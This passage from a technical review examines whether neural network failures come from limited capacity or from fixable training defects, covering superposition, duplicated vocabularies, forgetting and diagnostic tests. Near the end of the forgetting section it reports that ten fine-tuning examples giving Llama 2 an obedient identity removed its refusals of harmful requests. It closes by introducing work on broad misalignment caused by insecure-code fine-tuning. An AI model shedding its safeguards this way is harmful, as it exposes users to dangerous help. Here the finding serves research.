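Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models on data in which features ranged from always present to present only 10% of the time. As features became rarer, the models stored more of them per unit and generally became more vulnerable to attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the models more robust, and they then stored fewer features per unit. If real networks behave the same way, they give up storage to gain robustness, which is a capacity trade-off.

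However, making features rarer changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should have hidden the effect rather than caused it, because a model should be harder to attack when fewer features are active.

### Separating superposition from a lack of capacity

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues varied superposition more directly. In their main task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the input through a narrow layer before answering. The researchers could recompute the true class after each attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class, so invalid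 examples like those in CIFAR-10 could not distort the results.

When there are more classes than units in the narrow layer, the directions for different classes overlap. These overlaps predict the most effective attack, which changes each input according to how closely its direction aligns with the difference between the two class directions. The attacks found by a standard search program had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attacks.

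When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network represented each class in its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Because widening the layer also adds capacity, Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and added classes, and robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

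Adding classes also makes the task harder, so the result alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. Forcing one direction to be perpendicular is a better control, because it compares overlapping and separate features within one network. No experiment can completely separate superposition from limited width, since a layer cannot hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. When a network has to represent more features than that, superposition is a consequence of limited width rather than a rival explanation.

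The evidence is less direct in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of *vision transformers*, which apply the design of language models to images. When this layer had 2 units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack affected the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the layer had 10 units. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that robustness stayed low and about the same as the width changed. Reducing the overlap in this layer changed how the attacks worked but did not stop them.

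Features can also crowd together in a layer with plenty of room. In a transformer with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues increased *weight decay*, a common penalty on large parameters. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay produced this crowding, rather than the size of the network, so any resulting vulnerability could be a defect.

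Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ResNet18, a standard image network, by training *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could also make reconstruction more accurate. They also cite work by Bereska and others in which the estimated number of features sometimes rose as networks became more robust, apparently when the task was simple and capacity was ample.

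Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is necessary. Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly in their survey that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether superposition is necessary and how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training results from storing features further apart.

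## Defects that look like a lack of capacity

Training can fill a network with duplicates, so that it runs out of capacity sooner than it should. It can also leave a network unable to use knowledge it still stores, or cause a failure that appears in networks of every size. In all these cases, the network's scores can look like those of a network that is simply too small.

### One language in eight vocabularies

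Howe and Wingate gave every English token up to eight interchangeable copies, and their experiment shows how much harm duplicates can do. Their basic vocabulary has 16,384 tokens, so token 500 in the first version is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Each passage uses only one version, except in the paired data described below.

They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 131 billion tokens, and the loss levelled off at a higher value as they added vocabularies. In the model with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with one vocabulary, 4.09 with two, 4.24 with four and about 4.35 with eight. With eight vocabularies, the model typically gave the right token a probability about a third lower than with one. Training also became slower. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many updates to reach a loss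 of 4.5 with eight vocabularies as with one.

A network that had run out of capacity would show the same pattern. But the smaller of these two models had 73.4 million parameters with eight vocabularies and 14.7 million with one, because every token needs its own entries in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The layers between those tables stayed the same size.

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that these layers had enough capacity. Giving all copies of a token the same starting values removed the extra loss, even with eight vocabularies. They also trained a model on one vocabulary for a million updates, copied its learned table entries into the extra vocabularies, and continued training. The loss jumped but returned to the single-vocabulary level within about 2,000 updates.

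To find out what was using the network's capacity, the researchers put English in one vocabulary and varied the content of a second. When the second vocabulary carried Russian or more English, the loss on the first levelled off too high. When it carried random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as it did without a second vocabulary. Capacity therefore went to learnable patterns, as the knapsack model predicts. Part of Russian's effect may be a real trade-off, because Russian has patterns that English lacks, but a second copy of English adds nothing new to learn.

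### Attempts to merge the copies

To show the network that the copies mean the same thing, Howe and Wingate added passages that appear twice in a row, first in one vocabulary and then in another. After about 60,000 of the million updates, the models predicted the second half almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.04. Yet with most numbers of vocabularies, their loss on ordinary text hardly changed. They had learned to translate between the copies but still stored English separately for each.

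Paired passages helped only when there were many vocabularies. At about 1 billion parameters, they cut the extra loss from eight vocabularies roughly in half, but only when they made up at least half of the data. With two vocabularies, more paired data raised the extra loss from 0.15 to 0.24. Stronger weight decay helped a smaller model benefit from pairs with six vocabularies, but not with five.

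Howe and Wingate also added a loss that rewards the network for giving a passage similar internal patterns in two vocabularies, and different patterns from 31 other passages. This is a direct instruction to merge the copies, but it also worked better with more of them:

| Vocabularies | Extra loss without the added objective | Extra loss with it | Share of the extra loss removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
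| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

With two vocabularies, about 43% of the extra loss disappeared when each passage was compared with 511 others instead of 31. Howe and Wingate cannot explain why more duplication makes the problem easier to fix. A failed remedy does not prove that a network has no spare capacity, since a better solution was already available to the two-vocabulary model.

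### Larger models and real languages

Most of these results come from single runs of small models. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, repeated the test with 360 million and 7 billion parameters and measured facts instead of average loss. They scattered 2,048 invented facts through the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted

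accuracy in language A = a + b·(appearances in A) + c·(appearances in B)

and used c/b as a transfer score. A score of 10% means that ten appearances in the other language help as much as one appearance in the same language.

Between two copies of English with separate vocabularies, the transfer score was −2.6% in the smaller model and −1.5% in the larger one, so there was effectively no transfer. The score between English and Arabic was only slightly higher, at 0.9% in the smaller model. Increasing the model's size helped slightly, raising the score for real languages to 5.9% at 7 billion parameters.

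Giving the two copies of English the same starting values raised the score only to 78.6%, and matching tokens drifted apart again during training. This qualifies Howe and Wingate's finding that equal starting values remove the whole penalty. They measured average loss on ordinary text, where an incomplete transfer of rare facts might barely show. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share half of their values permanently, the score was 82.7%, but with a fifth shared it was only 8.6%.

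They also replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary before training, which raised the transfer score to as much as 12.6%. This method ignores context and grammar, yet it worked better than mixing the two languages within a text (2.2%) or rewarding similar internal patterns (2.5%). Most facts still did not transfer between the languages. These models had roughly the usual amount of training data for their size, so the waste here probably comes more from slow learning than from a full network.

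### A yardstick for wasted capacity

Real data don't come in perfect copies, so Howe and Wingate propose comparing three training runs. One model trains on a single presentation of the material, such as English text. The other two train on all the presentations, one with an ordinary shared vocabulary and the other with a separate vocabulary for each presentation. If the shared-vocabulary model does about as well as the single-presentation model, it has combined what the presentations have in common. If it only matches the separate-vocabulary model, it has learned each presentation more or less from scratch. If it does worse than the separate-vocabulary model, training on some presentations is hurting its performance on others.

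For English and Chinese Wikipedia, results for models with 87 million to 620 million parameters fell between those of the two reference runs but were much closer to those of the run with separate vocabularies, so the models had shared little between the languages. The runs lasted only 5,000 updates, and the larger models were far from fully trained, so the result describes early learning.

In the experiment with invented people, the model recalled fewer biographies when biographies and questions shared a vocabulary (18.8%) than when each had its own (51.5%). A model trained on one format with its own vocabulary recalled almost nothing in the other, so separate vocabularies did not help by letting the model use a fact in both formats.

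Howe and Wingate interpret this as competition for capacity, but a rough count of bits makes that doubtful. If the facts about each of the 15,000 people take about 50 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, they total 750,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 35 million parameters could store 70 million bits, so the facts would fill about 1% of its capacity, or 2% if it stored them twice. More likely causes are interference between the formats or training that was too slow to use the available capacity.

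The third run is an imperfect measure of how a network would behave without interference, because separate vocabularies add parameters and the two presentations still pass through the same layers.

### Accuracy that vanishes in 150 updates

Duplicates waste capacity while a network is learning. A network can also fail later, when further training makes it lose access to something it had already learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

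To check whether the facts were gone, they took the model at many points during this training, briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, which concerned different people. Retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not teach it the birthdays of people in the other half. Accuracy on that half was still close to 100% after the first 150 updates and 96% at the end of training, so almost all the facts had survived.

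The failure was also largely avoidable in a network of the same size:

| Training on the new people | Accuracy, old people | Accuracy, new people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions only | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Same, with the lowest layers frozen | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| New questions plus 20% of the old ones | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| New questions plus 50% of the old ones | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Even if the replayed questions account directly for 20 points of the 76.9%, the model answered most of the questions it did not see again. Freezing worked because the first 150 updates mostly undid what the model had learned about answering questions, and changes to the lowest layers contributed a lot to this. Removing the harmful direction from each update protected abilities well during safety training but failed here, reaching 13.3% at best, apparently because the harmful direction varied between training runs.

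Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. At first, the model resisted every harmful request in the test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity, it resisted none. Training on ten refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%. Ten examples are too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. But they might be enough to teach it to refuse everything, and a test made up only of harmful requests would not show whether that had happened.

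### How old facts disappear and return

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) works out a mechanism for this kind of loss. The researchers divided the possible answers to each question, such as the cities for "hometown", into two halves. A transformer first learned facts about 2,000 people with answers from the first half (group A) and 2,000 with answers from the second (group B). They then trained it on 500 new people with answers only from the second half.

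Recall of group B changed little at first. Recall of group A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. Group A never appeared in training again, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. The model was choosing answers from the wrong half, but even at the lowest point, 86% of the correct answers for group A still ranked first within their own half.

A very simple network shows the same three stages. Each fact i has a *key*, which stands for the question, and the network has to turn this key into the answer. The keys are

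k_i = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e_i

where μ is a direction that all the keys share, e_i is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A table of weights turns each key into a *hidden state* h_i. A normalization step rescales the state to a fixed length, and a final layer scores the possible answers.

Correcting one new fact also moves the hidden state of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. In a wide network, this overlap is close to α for any pair of facts. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore moves at a rate of

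dh_a/dt ≈ −α·δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states shift together. Because every new answer lies in the second half, the shift favours that half.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 8, its closest rival in the same half scores 5, and the best answer in the other half scores 4. If the shift adds 6 to every score in the other half, that best answer rises to 10 and wins. The correct answer still beats the rival in its own half by 3 points, so removing the shift would make it win again.

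Normalization explains why the shift later shrinks. If s is the length of the shift, it changes approximately as

ds/dt = α·√d·σ·(σ·G − s·F)/(s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the width of the network and σ is the length of the fact-specific part of each new hidden state. G measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and F measures how much the fact-specific parts do.

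Early in training, G is positive because the shift moves predictions into the correct half, and F is negative because the network is confidently wrong about the new people. Both terms make s grow. A larger shift takes up more of the fixed length and suppresses the wrong fact-specific parts, which lowers the loss. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, F becomes positive and G is close to zero. The shift now suppresses correct information, so training reduces the shift, and many of the old facts reappear.

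The changes specific to each old fact are small and point in different directions. Nothing systematically reverses them, so they build up and cause the slow decline at the end. Without the normalization step, the simple network never recovered. When the new answers came from both halves, the pushes mostly cancelled and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues checked the explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. That transformer had no feed-forward layers. In one with them, recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%, so the collapse was milder but followed the same course.

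### Removing one direction from a real model

The same group tried a related repair on OLMo 2, a published language model with 1 billion parameters, using 422 facts of which it recalled 87%. They taught it new facts about either invented people or real products, and then edited the total change that training had made to each table of weights. Any such change can be split into independent directions, ordered by strength. They removed the strongest one from each table:

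| New facts | Updates | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: edited | New facts: as trained | New facts: edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of equal strength had no effect on the old facts. Since the edit that recovered the facts involved no training, they must still have been in the model.

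The edited model lost many of the new facts, so the edit does not show that the model could recall everything at once. Undoing part of the training would also bring back old facts and lose new ones. But when both models recalled 34% of the facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, while the ordinary model, at that stage of its training, recalled 73%. The ordinary model was therefore inside the Pareto front for these two sets of facts at that stage.

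Continued training by itself restored some old facts, but only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues think this is because the answers about those people were random, so once the model had found the right group of answers, the shared direction could not help it choose among them. A car's name, by contrast, can hint at its maker, so the shift stays useful and training does not remove it. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the experiment used only one pretrained model.

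### Other repairs, and a limit to them

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each. They then applied a repair that keeps the strongest directions of each change to the weights and removes the many weak ones. Fine-tuning one model on medical questions had cut its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered about 88% of that loss without any data or training. Across all the damaged scores, it recovered 81% of the loss on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task, so little of the damage was necessary for the models to specialise.

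This seems to contradict the result for OLMo 2, where the strongest direction caused the harm, though in both cases the strongest directions carried much of the new learning. The two repairs may treat different kinds of damage. A shift common to all old facts should be concentrated in one strong direction, while scattered changes to individual skills could lie in the weak ones. Applying both repairs to the same models would test this.

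Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, instead attached a small corrective network to fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the specialised score. The corrective network adds about 0.13% more parameters, so the sizes are not strictly equal, but that is very little room to store general abilities again.

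Changing the prompt can be enough to recover a skill. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) took questions that models had answered correctly before further training but wrongly after it. Adding a meaningless string of characters to each question recovered more than 90% of the correct answers. But the researchers searched separately for each question's string, looking for one that would make the model produce the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. Such a search might also get a correct answer from a model that does not know it, especially when only two or three answers are possible.

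In their other test, they gave models the opening of a correct explanation. The first fifth revealed almost nothing about the answer, but it helped models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters recover part of their accuracy. On two language tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model needed 40% of the explanation to recover fully, and a model with half a billion parameters needed 80%. That much of the explanation may supply the reasoning itself, so the smallest model could really have lost some of the skill.

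A model can eventually lose knowledge that it has already stopped showing in its output. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then on text that left out half or more of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer. The time until a rule disappeared from the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until its internal representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two times in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

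Some forgotten skills cannot be restored without making the model worse at something else. Marek and colleagues trained a model with almost no spare capacity that could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and this kind of forgetting is a capacity trade-off.

### Failure at every size

A failure in networks of every size might suggest that the tasks are incompatible. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers on sums with single-digit numbers and on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". They withheld four sums from training (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5) to test whether a model had learned a rule. They conclude that no model both memorised the facts and extended the arithmetic to the withheld sums.

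| Parameters, joint training | Withheld sums, arithmetic alone | Capitals, alone | Addition, joint | Subtraction, joint | Capitals, joint | Withheld sums, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,140 | all correct | 8.2% | 31.2% | 39.4% | 2.0% | none correct |
| 6,640 | none correct | 100% | 95.0% | 97% | 87.6% | none correct |
| 22,680 | none correct | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | none correct |
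| 10.65 million | none correct | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | none correct |

The withheld sums make up 2% of each kind of arithmetic, so a score of 98% means a model solved every sum it had trained on. The two largest models therefore learned everything in both datasets. They failed only on the four withheld sums, which they also got wrong after training on arithmetic alone, so adding the capitals cannot explain that failure.

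A lack of capacity cannot explain the failure on the withheld sums either. A model with about 1,500 parameters solved them when trained only on arithmetic, so in principle a model with 10 million parameters has room for the same solution and all 50 capitals. The withheld sums did not contribute to the loss, so training did not favour that solution. By the definitions used here, this is a defect of generalization.

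The two smaller models may well have been short of capacity. The model with 6,640 parameters learned each task completely when trained on it alone but lost a little on both when trained on them together, and the next larger model did not. The smallest model's result is stranger, because its addition and subtraction scores each fell by more than 60 points under joint training, yet it recalled only one capital out of 50. It would have had a far better total score if it had ignored the capitals and got all the arithmetic right. That might not have given a lower training loss, since the loss covers every character of the sentences about capitals, and a model can reduce that part of the loss by learning common letters without recalling any capital.

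Barron and White argue more generally that small models are forced to learn rules while large ones memorise. Their experiment only weakly supports this. The evidence for a rule is four sums in one small model, and that model got none of the additions right when they extended the range of numbers to 19. The largest model had a different number of layers from the others and used a learning rate a thousand times lower. It did not improve on the withheld sums in a run of 1.5 million updates, but that run used an even lower learning rate.

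With more examples, the relationship between size and generalization can reverse. In the modular addition task that Huang and colleagues used, with about 5,000 training pairs instead of 196 sums, the larger models learned to answer new pairs. A tiny experiment can prove that a failure is possible without a shortage of parameters. How often large language models fail for the same reason depends on their data and training, which are unlike those of these four models.

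## Tests that tell a trade-off from a defect

A developer can find out why a model fails by changing one thing at a time, such as the loss weights, the size of the network or the prompt, and measuring both the failed behaviour and performance on every other objective. If a network of the same size does better on the failed behaviour and no worse on any other objective, that result alone shows the failure was a defect. No single result can prove a capacity trade-off, because that would require showing that no such network exists, so a trade-off has to be supported by several tests that agree.

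The developer first needs a list of everything the model is supposed to do, with a score for each item, because a repair can look free only because nobody measured what it damaged. Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random start. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

0.5·√(2/n)

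which is 0.7 points for single runs. Detecting a real cost of 0.2 points at two standard errors would take 50 runs of each kind. Few developers can afford that, so "no measured cost" often means only that the cost was smaller than the noise.

| Change | Held fixed | Capacity trade-off | Conflicting targets | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on the behaviour alone | Size, examples of the behaviour | Works, unless the network is too small even for this | Works if the conflict was with other data | Works if other tasks interfered; fails again if the examples were at fault |
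| Raise its weight | Size, number of updates | Improves, and something else gets worse | One answer gains what the other loses | Improves at no cost, or does not improve |
| Enlarge the network | Data, weights | Failure disappears | Failure stays | Often stays, but may shrink |
| Train longer | Size, data mixture | Levels off and stays there | Levels off at the lowest possible loss | Improves if learning was slow; otherwise levels off |
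| Add a prompt or a few examples | The network, or nearly all of it | No recovery, or recovery at a cost | Recovers once the prompt shows which answer applies | Often recovers on new items at little cost |
| Look for a better network | Size, objectives | None exists | None exists for the same data | One exists |
| Shrink the network | Data, weights | Goes early, with other behaviours of low value per bit | Much the same at every size | Fails while rarer and harder behaviours survive |

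A test can easily change more than one thing by accident. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a study of recurrent networks with about 40,000 parameters, compares two versions of a network that received sums as extra information. The versions differed in which sums they received, how accurate the sums were and how training supervised them, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of access to the sums.

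### Training on the behaviour alone

In one test, the developer trains the network on the behaviour alone, keeping the network's size and the examples of the behaviour the same. If the network succeeds, this rules out only that it was completely unable to learn the behaviour. Success would also be expected if the original failure came from interference or from a capacity trade-off, as with the network of width 3 that learned almost all of a rare task once it had nothing else to learn.

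Failure is more informative, because if the network still fails with no competing objectives, competition cannot be the whole explanation. Either the behaviour alone needs more capacity than the network has, or the examples or the training method are faulty. A rough count of the bits the behaviour needs can help decide which.

If a behaviour made up 2% of the original training data, a new run on that behaviour alone with the same number of updates gives the network 50 times as much training on it. Success could then come from the extra training rather than from the freed capacity, so the developer should also try a run with the original number of examples of that behaviour.

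*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many associations 11 language models could recall from their prompts, with and without unrelated filler text. Filler lowered recall even when the prompt contained only one association. In Pythia-410M, it cut recall of that association by more than half. Since the model could recall one association without the filler, the loss was due to interference rather than limited capacity.

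Filler also roughly halved the models' effective capacity, which fell in 10 of the 11 models. This measure compares each model's recall with its best recall without filler. Using the best recall with filler as the reference for the filler condition would have hidden the damage to single associations, so a developer should score both conditions against the same reference.

A developer can also compare the gain from training a model on two skills together with the gains from training on each alone. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) did this for reasoning and tool use, with six versions of a model each answering every question 50 times. Each skill improved the base model, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, mostly because of questions that either skill could solve alone.

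When a model trained on two skills together improves by less than the sum of the separate gains, part of the shortfall can arise because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the base model solves a question 20% of the time and training on either skill alone raises this to 90%. Adding the two 70-point gains to the starting level predicts 160%, so a jointly trained model that always gets the question right would fall 60 points short even with no interference between the skills. The comparison is safer on questions where the predicted total stays well below 100%.

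### Raising the weight

In this test, the developer gives the behaviour more weight in the loss or a larger share of the training data, and keeps the network's size and the number of updates the same. The most useful measurement is the new network's total loss under the *original* loss weighting.

Suppose code has a weight of 0.98 and a loss of 1.00, and Portuguese has a weight of 0.02 and a loss of 2.00, for a weighted total of 1.020. The developer doubles the weight on Portuguese, and its loss falls to 1.60. If the loss on code rises to 1.01, the total under the original weights is 1.0218, slightly worse than before, as expected from a capacity trade-off. If the loss on code stays at 1.00, the total falls to 1.012, so the original training missed a better network of the same size.

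If fixing a failure makes a network worse at other tasks, that does not prove a trade-off, because the networks before and after the fix may both be well inside the Pareto front. The training method may have only moved from one poor compromise to another. Declines can also be too small to detect on individual tests, since 5 points spread evenly over 50 tests is 0.1 points on each. The total loss reveals such declines better, provided it covers everything the developer cares about.

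If giving the training examples more weight does not improve the behaviour at all, the examples may not cover the cases that fail. For example, doubling the weight on Portuguese conversations may not improve responses to Portuguese requests about code if none of those conversations involve code.

### Changing the size of the network

The developer enlarges the network by adding layers or width, then trains it on the same data with the same weighting. Testing several sizes is better than testing two, because performance can improve suddenly as size increases. The models that Gu and colleagues trained on biographies and web text recalled almost none of the people in the biographies up to a certain size, so doubling a network well below that size would have shown no improvement.

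Larger networks also have less interference between tasks and learn more from each example, so improvement with size does not prove a capacity shortage. Comparing networks at the same loss on ordinary text, as Huang and colleagues did, removes some of the difference in learning speed. To check for interference, the developer can divide the network's existing parameters between the tasks. If each task does better with its own smaller share, the network was not short of parameters.

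*EMAN* (2026) gives an example of a real capacity shortage. It tests a method that can add a block of parameters, called a path, during training. Each path could represent three independent patterns, and the network had to learn three prediction tasks.

When the tasks together needed three patterns, the method added no path in any of three runs, and the network explained 90.2% of the variation in the answers, the same as an ordinary shared network. When the tasks together needed six patterns, the method added a path in every run, and the variation explained rose from 48.4% to 86.6%. A version that went through the method's change of phase but added no path stayed at 48.3%, so the gain came from the extra path.

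The method did not change the first network, so the experiment does not show that extra parameters would have been useless there. The researchers also knew how many patterns the tasks needed because they had built the tasks, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, propose a measure of incompatibility that borrows a limit from physics. Suppose four tasks each have an outcome of +1 or −1, called a, a′, b and b′. Let

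S = average(ab) + average(ab′) + average(a′b) − average(a′b′)

For any set of outcomes, the four terms add up to a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′). One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so S lies between −2 and 2. A value outside that range means no single set of joint outcomes could produce all four correlations.

In their experiments, networks with little capacity could exceed the limit once they had begun to learn the tasks, and the excess disappeared as capacity grew. Limited capacity is therefore a likely cause in those networks. But this evidence still comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so a developer who used the measure on another network would have to rule out the other effects of size.

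A developer can test for a trade-off by training smaller networks on the same data mixture and recording the order in which behaviours fail. If limited capacity causes the failures, the first behaviours to fail should be those that reduce the loss least per bit of capacity they use. If a common, simple behaviour fails while rare, complicated ones survive, that points to a defect or to conflicting training examples.

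The order is hard to predict for natural tasks, because researchers have no good measure of how complex those tasks are. Cutting parameters out of a finished network is a different test from training a smaller one, because it damages whatever those parameters happened to store, while a network trained at the smaller size could have arranged its knowledge differently.

### Training longer

This test changes only the number of training updates. Steady improvement means the network had not finished learning. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) point out in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that too little data, a restricted representation and incomplete training can all produce similar learning curves.

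They separate the effects of data and capacity in a model that predicts each word from the one before. The model has a vocabulary of d words and passes each word through a layer of fixed random numbers with width N. They analyse the best predictor at each width, so incomplete training plays no part. If all words are equally common and have appeared in the data, their result for the extra squared error caused by the narrow layer simplifies to

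extra error ≈ A·(1 − N/d) + (1 − A)·(d − N)/n

where n is the number of training examples and A, between 0 and 1, measures how predictable the next word is. The first term is the lasting cost of the narrow layer, and the second comes from chance variation in a limited sample.

With 10,000 words, a width of 2,500 and A = 0.2, the first term is 0.15. The second is 0.06 with 100,000 examples and 0.0006 with 10 million. A hundred times as much data therefore lowers the extra error from 0.21 to about 0.15, and adding more barely lowers it further. Widening the layer to 10,000 removes the first term.

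In a real network, a flat curve can have other causes. Howe and Wingate's models levelled off too high because they stored the same language several times. A learning rate that falls close to zero also flattens the curve, even if the network could still learn more. With grokking, a flat score on new items can still rise late in training.

### Recovering the behaviour without much training

The developer tries to recover the behaviour by adding an instruction to the prompt or training briefly on a few examples, then tests it on items not used in the recovery. Otherwise, the examples themselves may have taught the model what the test measures. Zheng and colleagues retrained their model on questions about some people and tested it on questions about others.

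A short prompt can teach a network very little. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 332 bits, while a network with 3 billion parameters can store about 6 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Such a prompt can tell the network to use Portuguese, but it is too short to teach the grammar. A long prompt with worked solutions, however, can supply much of the answer, and a refresh of a hundred or more updates may teach the skill again.

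The developer also has to run the other tests with the instruction in place, because an instruction that gets the model to explain its code in Portuguese may also make it solve fewer problems. Failure to recover the behaviour is weaker evidence than recovery, because a different instruction might have worked.

### Looking for a better network of the same size

This test follows from the definition of a defect. The developer can use any method to find the better network, such as other random starts, a different data order, another optimizer, replaying old training data, or imitating a larger model that already does everything. The final network must have no more parameters than the original, including those in any adapter or corrective network.

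Trying many methods and keeping the best result overstates the improvement, so the chosen method needs a second test on new items. A better network can exist even when a search fails to find it, as Howe and Wingate's models with two vocabularies showed.

A failed search is stronger evidence of a trade-off if the same methods succeed where a solution is known to exist. The developer could plant a repairable defect, for instance by training a network of the same size on data with deliberate duplicates. If the methods cannot repair it, their failure on the real problem is weak evidence. The three-run yardstick for wasted capacity is another check when the suspected waste is duplication.

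### One example, two causes

The numbers in the next table are invented. A model with 3 billion parameters solves 70% of coding problems, and native speakers accept 60% of its explanations as correct Portuguese. Repeat runs differ by one or two percentage points.

| Test | If a trade-off: Portuguese | If a trade-off: code | If a defect: Portuguese | If a defect: code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
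| As trained | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Portuguese explanations alone | 92% | not tested | 93% | not tested |
| Double weight on Portuguese | 74% | 66% | 91% | 70% |
| Four times the parameters | 90% | 78% | 65% | 78% |
| Four times the updates | 60% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Instruction in the prompt, new requests | 61% | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| Best of 20 other training methods | 62% | 69% | 94% | 71% |
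| Half the parameters | 31% | 65% | 57% | 62% |

Training on Portuguese alone gives almost the same result for a trade-off as for a defect, so it does not help to tell them apart. Longer training does not help either.

In the trade-off case, giving Portuguese extra weight raises its score by 14 points and lowers the code score by 4. The instruction has no effect, so the model probably has no more ability in Portuguese than it normally shows. Halving the network cuts the Portuguese score by almost half and the code score by only 5 points. All of this evidence suggests a trade-off, although a twenty-first training method might still succeed. The developer can choose a different compromise or pay for a larger network.

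In the defect case, doubling the weight raises the Portuguese score by 31 points without lowering the code score. If those were the only two objectives, this result would be enough to rule out a trade-off. The instruction works just as well without retraining, so the model could already write good Portuguese but did not do so for code. A likely cause is that the training data had many Portuguese conversations but few Portuguese explanations of code. A developer who tried only the larger network would see a gain of 5 points and might wrongly conclude that the model needed to be even larger.

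Conflicting examples could also produce a score of 60%, if 60% of the explanations in the training data were in Portuguese and the rest in English. An instruction would help in that case too. But doubling the weight on all of those examples would leave their proportions unchanged, so the score would stay at about 60%.

### Adapter rank and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) tested whether a shortage of capacity in the fine-tuning caused this.

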